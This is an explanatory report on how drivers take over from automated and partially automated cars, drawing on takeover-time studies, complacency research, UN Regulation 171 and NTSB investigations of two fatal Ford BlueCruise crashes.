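combined acceleration = √(lengthwise² + sideways²)

A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² reaches a combined acceleration of 6.4 m/s². The higher it is, the closer the tyres are to losing their grip.

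The measures can contradict one another. A driver who brakes hard for an obstacle gets a longer minimum time to collision, which counts as a good result, but may be hit from behind. Many researchers avoid the problem by measuring only takeover time. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, assessed 107 papers in full and excluded 21 because they contained no objective measure of quality.

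### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran the best-known experiment on takeover quality, reported in *Take over!*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway, and told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. After about 14 minutes, while the driver was doing a visual search task on a screen, the car in front swerved aside and revealed a crash in the lane. The takeover request came at the same moment, 5 seconds before the car would have reached the crash for half the drivers and 7 seconds before for the rest. The middle lane was free.

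Another 17 people drove the same route manually and received no warning. Gold and colleagues excluded four people from the automated group because the crash had already caught their attention, and four from the manual group because of motion sickness or technical problems.

| Group | Drivers analysed | First braking | First steering | Mean peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 s | 15 | 2.06 s | 2.27 s | 6.81 m/s² |
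| Automated, 7 s | 13 | 3.10 s | 3.65 s | 5.67 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 s | 5 | – | – | 2.89 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 s | 8 | – | – | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with the shorter budget responded about a second sooner and braked more often. Three of them were so overwhelmed that they stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers with 7 seconds split the extra time between deciding and manoeuvring. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with the shorter budget first braked or steered after 2.10 seconds, which left them 2.9 seconds to avoid the crash. Those with 7 seconds did so after 2.89 seconds, which left them 4.1.

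In both automated groups, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulders before changing lanes. Gold and colleagues point out that drivers could have collided with a car in their blind spot. They could not tell whether the manual drivers were more careful, because those drivers did not wear eye trackers.

The acceleration figures are much stronger evidence of a difference between automated and manual drivers than of a difference between the two automated groups. Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups as a multiple of the typical spread within them, and 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, *d* is about 1.3 between automated and manual drivers at 5 seconds and 1.2 at 7 seconds. Between the two automated groups it is 0.3, and the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment would need roughly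 160 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people who have stopped watching the road drive more roughly when they take over, but weak evidence that 7 seconds is better than 5. Even with 7 seconds, drivers taking over from automation had a mean peak almost twice that of manual drivers with 5. Each driver faced the crash only once, so nobody could learn from an earlier attempt, which is an advantage over most other designs. But the drivers had practised with the takeover request beforehand, and most were young.

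### The first forty seconds

A driver who has avoided the obstacle may still drive unsteadily. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. Forty-six people completed the experiment in a simulator at the University of Leeds, and the analysis covers 37 of them, aged 28 to 67. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. The system switched off after six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds or more.

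Variation in lane position was low for the first 10 seconds after the handover, rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds, and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Small steering corrections followed a similar pattern. Merat and colleagues interpret the first 10 seconds as a delay before drivers really resumed control. The automation had left the car in the middle of its lane on a gently curving road, so it could probably go some way without much steering. Measuring only those 10 seconds would therefore have shown excellent lane keeping even though the drivers were hardly steering.

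Drivers' gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds after the system switched off because they had been looking away from the road. When it switched off after a fixed time, they looked at the road ahead for a fairly steady share of the time. Merat and colleagues attribute the difference partly to predictability, but in the first case the system also switched off when drivers were distracted, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of predictability and distraction.

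At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. If a second hazard appeared soon after the first, the driver would still be settling down. This does not mean a driver needs 40 seconds' warning, since Gold and colleagues' drivers began to avoid a crash within a few seconds. The Leeds experiment had no drive that was manual throughout, so it shows when steering stopped changing but not whether it had returned to normal.

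### Time budgets and distracting tasks across studies

Chance can strongly affect the results of single experiments of this size. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments on Level 3 systems from 48 articles, and included measures of both timing and quality. Distracting tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks that place the same demands on the driver as driving does, such as reading, which occupies the eyes. The evidence that shorter time budgets made takeovers worse was weak. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no effect in the forms tested so far.

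This agrees with Gold and colleagues' results, where disengagement from driving mattered far more than a two-second difference in the time budget. One likely reason is that drivers compensate for a short budget by responding sooner. Weaver and DeLucia still recommend giving drivers more time while the automation is active, which is reasonable because weak evidence of harm does not show that short budgets are safe.

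*Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) gives effect sizes for different kinds of task, but only for takeover time. Drivers took longer to take over when they were doing an active task instead of monitoring the system (*d* = 0.66), had to put something down (*d* = 0.63), or used their eyes for the task (*d* = 0.33). If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, an effect of 0.63 is about 0.9 seconds. A driver who takes over quickly may still drive badly, and Shi and Bengler warn against drawing any conclusion about takeover quality from these figures.

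Most experiments also give the driver a single task throughout, whereas an owner may switch between messaging, watching a film and eating. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, varied this with 32 people in a simulator and found that a mix of tasks and frequent switching between them significantly affected how participants took over.

### When more warning stops helping

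Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. They are poor when the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, improve as the budget grows beyond it, and slowly decline once the budget is needlessly long.

The rising half of the curve is better supported than the falling half. Liang and colleagues drew the curve from a qualitative reading of the literature and call for experiments to measure it. They judge outcomes by comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety to stay high after the peak, so the decline does not show that a driver given 30 seconds is more likely to crash than one given 10. Preferences also differ, and in one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

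The strongest safety argument against a very early request is that the driver may take it for a false alarm. At 130 km/h, a request 30 seconds before a closed lane comes more than a kilometre before the cones. The driver looks up from a newspaper, sees an ordinary road and a car that is driving well, and may conclude that the system has made a mistake. That conclusion is reasonable if earlier requests were false. The driver may then go back to reading, or respond more slowly next time.

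Some experimental evidence supports this. Researchers cited by Liang and colleagues tested two-stage warnings, in which one signal tells the driver to prepare and a second tells them to act. Drivers were more satisfied with a 7-second gap between the signals than with a 9-second gap, and they paid more attention to the distracting task during the longer gap. A car could probably reduce the problem by giving the reason and the distance along with the request, at least when it knows them from a map.

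### A budget fitted to the driver

Liang and colleagues' remedy is a budget that changes with the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left to steer or brake after the first input. Across the reviewed studies that recommended a time budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so most of the budget was for the manoeuvre.

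In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 drivers in a simulator in Delft to find a suitable buffer. The car drove itself at 100 km/h and issued a takeover request 7 seconds, or 194 metres, before reaching a crash in its lane. Each driver took over nine times, once for every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three difficulty levels of a memory task. Drivers watched a blue box move and pressed a button when its position matched the current target, the previous position or the one before that, depending on the level.

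None of the drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The memory task had a smaller effect. It shortened the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel less safe, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Results were best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds.

That last result does not show why drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds did well. The researchers fixed the budget at 7 seconds but did not set the buffer, which was the time left after the driver's first input. Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds were therefore those who had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have done well because they had more time left, because they were more skilled, or because the traffic was light. Only an experiment that gave similar drivers different budgets could separate these explanations.

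Liang and colleagues also asked drivers how much time they would have liked, and derived a rule for the time budget from the answers. The system adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule awkwardly gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds gets a budget of 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4.

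The budgets from this rule were closer to drivers' preferences than the fixed 7 seconds, with a 13% smaller average error. But most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, and the rule always gives more, so a longer fixed budget might have done as well. No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget.

### Predicting the driver's response

An adaptive budget needs a prediction before the request goes out. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) investigated what such a prediction might use. It analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in an experiment of the same design and compared the drivers' situation awareness with their spare capacity. Situation awareness is how well a driver perceives and understands the surroundings and anticipates what will happen next. Spare capacity is the driver's ability minus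 the demands of the task.

The researchers first trained a model on fixed characteristics such as age, driving experience and style. They then added measures of each property, taken from questionnaires and eye tracking, and checked how much the average prediction error fell.

| Predicted quantity | Error reduction with situation awareness | Error reduction with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 13% | Not significant |
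| Pressing the button for manual control | 10% | Not significant |
| Takeover time | 6% | 11% |
| Sharpest steering | Not significant | 18% |
| Strongest acceleration | Not significant | 18% |
| Hardest braking | Not significant | 16% |

Situation awareness helped predict the quick, almost automatic responses, and spare capacity helped predict how smoothly people drove afterwards. This is further evidence that the speed and quality of a response depend on partly different factors. Neither improved predictions of the minimum time to collision.

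A car could not use all of these measures. Drivers rated their own ability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover, and someone who had just braked hard may have given a low rating for that reason. Some of the eye-tracking measures, such as how soon the driver checked the mirrors, describe the takeover too. The model's predictions of takeover time were off by an average of 1.0 second with fixed characteristics alone and 0.9 seconds with everything included. A 5-second buffer would cover errors of that size, but it would not be enough if the system failed to detect that the driver was asleep.

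### Events the system did not foresee

The remedy works best for a planned exit, such as the end of the motorway. If the system predicts that a driver with a newspaper will need 5 seconds, it adds 5.3 seconds and issues the request 10.3 seconds before the exit, or earlier if the rules require it.

For an unplanned event, the sensors' range and the car's speed determine the maximum time budget. If the system in the traffic jam recognises the cones only 60 metres ahead, about 4 seconds remain. A driver who needs 5 seconds cannot take over in time, even if the system predicts this correctly, so the car would have to brake or steer by itself. Liang and colleagues accept this limit and intend adaptive budgets mainly for situations without time pressure. They say that when another car suddenly cuts in, the system should issue a request or take evasive action at once.

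A system could prepare for such events by adapting its speed in advance. If its sensors can recognise a blocked lane at 250 metres, it would have to drive no faster than 24 metres a second, or about 87 km/h, to guarantee 10.3 seconds for the driver with the newspaper. For a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2 seconds, the same rule would allow 108 km/h. The car would slow down when the driver started to read, which owners might dislike. The calculation would also hold only for hazards that the sensors recognise at that distance.

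A system that fails silently gives no warning, so there is no time budget to adapt, however accurately the system can predict the driver's response. The Munich and Delft experiments do not cover silent failures, because the simulated car always detected the crash ahead and warned the driver. At 130 km/h, a driver who gets no warning and happens to look up 60 metres before the cones has 1.7 seconds left, which is less than Gold and colleagues' faster group took on average to touch the brake.

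## Complacency in laboratory and road studies

A Level 2 system depends on the driver watching the road throughout. Long before cars had such systems, psychologists doubted that people could do this. They usually call the problem complacency, meaning too little monitoring of automation that has mostly worked. Later studies found that drivers look away more as they get used to a system, and that some hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

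### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine timing of control movements. An experienced operator who has only monitored the system for a long time may therefore control it like an inexperienced one. Operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is already wrong.

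Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who must take over within seconds has to decide with very little information.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A driver faces the same difficulty when a car passes its limit without warning. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

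The most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get almost no practice in daily work. Nobody can train for unknown faults, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies. She wants a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of a failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

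The paper is based on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Its point about fading skills applies only partly to today's drivers, because most still drive manually on other trips. It may apply more to people who learn to drive with automation. Bainbridge already worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

The point about attention applies better to driving, although a road offers more to look at than a row of steady gauges. People who supervised a simulated partially automated car for 40 minutes detected fewer hazards as time went on. They also reported stress and a high workload, so boredom alone does not explain the decline.

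### An experiment with unreliable gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any fault the computer missed.

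Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in detail a version of the method with 24 adults. Four gauges fluctuated around their central positions, and 16 times in every 10-minute block one of them drifted away. Normally a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within 4 seconds. When the automation failed, there was no warning, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

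| Condition | Faults the computer caught in each block | Faults left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | Alternately 14 and 9 | Alternately 2 and 7 |

In the first block, detection rates did not differ significantly between participants whose automation had constant reliability and those whose automation had variable reliability. From the second block on, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still performed worse than the variable-reliability group.

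In the 1993 experiments, the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then detected failures very efficiently whatever the computer's reliability. They could see the faults, so the other two tasks must have drawn their attention away. This may also explain why an earlier experiment with a simulated air traffic control display found no loss of alertness when a computer helped people look for conflicts.

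Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people judge the automation early on and do not revise that judgement while its behaviour stays the same. Variable reliability would lead them to keep reassessing it. If this also applies to cars, manufacturers may encourage complacency by trying to make their systems as consistent as possible.

The automation in these experiments was far less reliable than a car's. Even at its best, it missed a fault every five minutes on average. The researchers suspected that complacency could also affect performance with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this. Some blocks had only two failures, so a person's detection rate in each of those blocks could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and the results depend on averages over small groups.

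### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research since these experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency as a way of allocating attention. When several tasks compete for their attention, people shift it from the automated task to the manual ones. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone does not prevent it.

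Dekker and Hollnagel, in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), object that "complacency" only relabels what happened. If an investigator infers complacency from a missed failure, complacency cannot explain why the person missed it. The word also implies blame. A coding manual for aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance".

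In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argue that it is rational to check a reliable instrument less often than an unreliable one. Nobody can look everywhere at once, so even someone with the best strategy will miss some failures. Before calling a person complacent, researchers would have to work out how often that person should have checked the instruments.

A simple calculation shows why sensible choices by drivers can still undo much of the benefit of better automation:

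unhandled failures per hour = failures per hour × share of failures the driver misses

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100 hours and the driver misses 5% of the failures, so one failure goes unhandled every 2,000 hours. If engineers improved the system to fail once in 1,000 hours and the driver stayed as attentive, one failure would go unhandled every 20,000 hours. But the driver now has less reason to watch, because almost every hour passes without trouble. If the driver therefore misses 40% of failures, one goes unhandled every 2,500 hours. The system fails a tenth as often, but unhandled failures fall by only 20%.

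Parasuraman and Manzey answer the objection that complacency is a circular concept by defining it through behaviour. A person is complacent if they monitor an automated system less often than some standard requires and the system's performance suffers as a result. The standard might be an optimal checking rate or how often people check the same instruments when working manually. Researchers can measure checking with an eye tracker before any failure occurs, so they need not infer it from the outcome.

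The 1992 experiment gives both sides some support. Rational participants should have checked a computer that missed 7 of 16 faults more often than one that missed 2. Yet the two groups with constant reliability did not differ significantly, which counts against a purely rational explanation, although the groups were small. However, the researchers had told everyone to supervise the computer but also to focus on tracking and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions.

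Critics are therefore right that a missed failure does not prove someone monitored too little, and a driver who monitors too little may have good reasons. It is still unsafe for a Level 2 car to rely on that driver.

### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested whether drivers who keep watching the road will also act. In three experiments on a test track, 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid.

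Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an object they were looking at. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes either. Given the sample size, the true rate for similar drivers in the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

The rate on real roads may be lower. Some drivers may have judged the bag harmless, and people on a test track may assume the researchers have removed any real danger. But the rate could also be higher, because owners have months, rather than half an hour, to learn that their car usually copes.

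*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson, 2018) offers a theory that helps to explain these crashes. Its account of driving builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to reduce any difference between the prediction and the actual input. A driver whose car has handled everything so far may predict that it will handle the obstacle too. Seeing the obstacle is consistent with that prediction until the car fails to slow down.

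A driver who waits for the system to brake may respond too late. Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h is 4 seconds from a stationary vehicle when the vehicle comes into view. The driver expects the system to start braking when the car is 2.5 seconds away, takes half a second to realise that it has not, and needs another second to start braking. The car is then one second, or about 19 metres, from the vehicle, and even with hard braking at 8 m/s² it will hit the vehicle at nearly 30 km/h. A driver in manual control who responds as soon as the vehicle appears, and also takes a second to start braking, can stop with more than 30 metres to spare.

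A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, similarly found that automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but that with Level 2 automation they made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and came closer to a collision, than when driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

Holding the wheel does not seem to solve the problem. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) compared test-track drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel with drivers who did not, and found no difference in how they responded to the obstacle. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. This fits the explanation based on expectation, but the study measured trust rather than assigning it, so trust may not have caused the crashes.

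Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make the driver's role impossible to misunderstand. Their instructions to drivers show how difficult the second option is.

### A month on real roads

Test-track studies cannot show how drivers' habits develop over weeks. To study this, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to record volunteers driving instrumented cars.

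*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on a trial with 20 volunteers. The cars were a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they took both hands off the wheel, used a mobile phone or operated the car's electronics.

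After a month with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Pilot Assist had a larger effect than adaptive cruise control alone.

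Coding complacency from drivers' behaviour is reliable because observers can see the behaviour on video, but it includes drivers who took their hands off the wheel while watching the road carefully and leaves out those who held the wheel while thinking about something else.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 Volvo S90 drivers in three groups over a month. According to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, one group had the standard software, another had better lane centring and the third had improved attention reminders. The first two groups were distracted more often in the second half of the month than in the first, while the third was about equally distracted in both halves.

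IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that all three groups of drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. Distractions included checking a phone or eating a sandwich, which drivers did much more often with the system than without it. Reagan could not say whether the software caused the differences between the groups.

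Drivers chose when to switch the system on, which makes its effect hard to isolate. They may have used it mainly on quiet motorways, where they would have looked away more even without it, or switched it on because they wanted to send a message. These choices don't explain the growth over several weeks as easily, unless drivers also changed where they used the system. Volunteers who knew a camera was recording them may have behaved better than ordinary owners.

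In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues analysed 290 occasions when drivers themselves disengaged Tesla's Level 2 system. The drivers looked at the road less before taking over than afterwards, and they did not compensate with longer glances ahead. Part of the difference may arise because drivers often take over when something on the road needs attention.

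Drivers may also look away when the system ends its support. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* that drivers then searched for information, possibly about why the system had stopped or whether it was still on. The researchers suggest that clearer displays could speed up recovery.

These studies show that inattention becomes common and often increases with use, but none of them measured crashes or tested whether drivers would have caught a dangerous failure. They therefore do not show how much risk inattention adds, which depends on how many failures drivers miss as well as how long they look away. Fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, another Level 2 system, show that inattention can be deadly.

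### What steering sensors and cameras detect

Level 2 cars use driver monitoring to limit inattention. A torque sensor measures the twisting force on the steering wheel, which shows whether somebody is moving it. It may miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and it cannot detect where the driver is looking. A camera can estimate the direction of the eyes or the head.

Drivers learn what a sensor requires of them. In a second IIHS and AgeLab study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car issued a reminder when its torque sensor did not detect the driver's hands. IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports 3,858 warnings, or about 276 per driver.

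Drivers responded to reminders in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, according to Malay Mail (2024). IIHS found that many quickly learned the interval between reminders. The quick responses show that drivers could still hear a warning and move a hand, but not that they knew what was happening on the road, because nudging a wheel can become as automatic as copying numbers into Bainbridge's log.

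In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user of Tesla's systems described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, after which the car beeped and told the driver to take over. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. A poorly designed check can therefore end the automation when the driver is distracted or does not expect it.

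Researchers at Delft University of Technology, including de Winter, tested the reverse arrangement with 91 people in a simulator, where the person drives and the computer takes control only if an eye tracker detects distraction. The car does not indicate whether this backup is active, to discourage drivers from relying on it. Drivers stay in practice and do not have to supervise a machine for long periods, but people who buy automation to avoid driving would gain much less from this arrangement.

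### UN Regulation No. 171

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for Level 2 systems. Its introduction warns that the better a system works, the more likely the driver is to trust it always and to supervise it less over time. Manufacturers must have strategies to prevent this overreliance, and their customer materials must not mislead people about what the system can do.

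In its original version, the regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver's hands leave the wheel for more than 5 seconds at speeds above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to put them back. It may wait up to 5 seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is looking where the driving task requires. The rules are stricter for a driver who looks away. The table gives the latest permitted time for each response and the distance a car covers by then at 130 km/h.

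| Time since the driver looked away | Response | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Instruction to take direct control | 469 m |
| 18 s | Start of an automatic safe stop | 650 m |

These limits are tighter than those for Level 3 availability checks, but even the first 5 seconds are a long time for a driver who is supposed to notice any failure immediately.

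The driver's gaze must return to a relevant area for at least 0.2 seconds to count as attention, or longer if the situation requires it. If 0.2 seconds were always enough, a driver could alternate between looking at a phone for 4.8 seconds and glancing at the road for 0.2, and so look away 96% of the time without triggering the 5-second request. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, but lets them choose the method.

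UNECE also states that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. The 21 test-track drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle, so a camera that tracked only gaze direction would not have warned them.

This matters because the regulation lets a manufacturer declare limits that its Level 2 system cannot recognise, provided it documents them and convinces the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe. The driver has to make up for what the system misses, although the regulation expects drivers to supervise good systems less.

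Newer versions of the rules rely more on the camera. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a UN working party endorsed changes in January 2026 that let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during such manoeuvres on motorways, but not on other roads. ETSC objects that a driver who looks ahead may still be thinking about something else.

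The test-track results support ETSC's concern, but they do not show that holding the wheel is safer, since it made no difference in those tests. A camera can also detect a driver looking at a phone, which a torque sensor misses. Letting drivers take their hands off the wheel may still strengthen their expectation that the car will act by itself.

China and Norway raised similar doubts, asking whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules before extending them, according to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and did not aim to correct safety problems in earlier versions. Norway also warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system could bring Level 2 too close to an ADS.

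The working party sent the changes for a vote in June 2026. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) describes stronger monitoring and warnings in the same proposal, and regular reports from manufacturers on how their systems perform in use. Another draft change, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, adds an assessment of changes in the driver's gaze direction. This might identify a driver who stares ahead without checking the mirrors, although moving eyes do not prove that the driver expects to act. In May, the working party also proposed allowing hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads, and UNECE scheduled a vote on this for November.

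A separate regulation, adopted in 2026, covers systems that warn drivers who have looked away from the driving task for too long. UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records 35 votes in favour and none against.

EU governments may vote on 15 December 2026 on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

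## Crash investigations where no takeover request came

Studies of complacency show that drivers look away more as they get used to a Level 2 system, but these studies rarely capture a case in which both the system and the driver miss something. Crash investigators start from such cases. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does most of this work. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

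In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB reconstructed two crashes that happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. Three people in or beside the stationary vehicles died. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, in hands-free mode, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

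### San Antonio and Philadelphia

Neither car issued a takeover request for the obstacle, and neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away. The only alerts the drivers received in the last half-minute before the crash were reminders to look at the road.

| Time before impact | San Antonio, 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | Philadelphia, 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 86 s | – | Car enters hands-free mode |
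| 29 to 26 s | Alert to look at the road | Alert to look at the road |
| 12 s | Clear line of sight to a stationary Honda begins | – |
| 8 s | Second alert to look at the road | – |
| 5 s | Driver is looking mostly at the centre screen | Clear line of sight to a stationary Hyundai begins, unless traffic hides it |
| 2 s | – | Sensors track another car moving out of the lane |
| 0.4 s | – | Sensors detect the Hyundai about 15 m ahead |
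| Under 0.2 s | – | System requests a collision warning |
| Impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the 30 seconds before the crash, the driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 seconds in total. In the last 5 seconds, the driver looked at the screen for 4 seconds and at the road for 1, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Ford's driver monitoring alerted drivers only after they looked away for 5 seconds without a break, and even a 0.2-second glance ahead restarted the count. It therefore classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

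Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must also issue an alert when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks ahead for 2 seconds. The San Antonio driver would probably have triggered that alert.

In Philadelphia, the monitor failed in a different way. It recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds, but a photograph from the same camera shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car. Whenever that person looked at the phone, the system recorded a gaze through the windscreen.

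The Ford in the Philadelphia crash also recorded what its sensors detected. The Hyundai had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota in the left lane, and a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around them. The Ford's combined radar and camera data showed no vehicle in its path from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact. When the Hyundai appeared in the data, the system gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. In San Antonio, the unit that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash, so investigators could not determine whether the sensors had detected the Honda.

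The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to driver distraction, probably by the navigation display, and traced the distraction to overreliance on the automation. Contributing factors were the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the middle lane. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may explain why the Honda had stopped there.

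In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the Ford driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction, probably by the phone. Investigators estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal standard of 0.08. The car was also travelling about 27 mph over the speed limit in a roadworks zone. A driver this drunk might well have crashed in a car without BlueCruise, so the Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated.

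### A limit the engineers knew about

BlueCruise did not malfunction in either crash. Ford had designed its cruise control not to respond to stationary vehicles at high speed, because the sensors might mistake a bridge or a sign for a car and make the car brake needlessly. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives 62 mph. Hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, so between the threshold and 80 mph the car depended on emergency braking or the driver to stop for a stationary vehicle. Ford told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking of that generation to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at such speeds in the dark.

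The owner's manual did not mention the threshold. Since the car is driving normally when it crosses 65 mph, nothing would alert a driver to the change.

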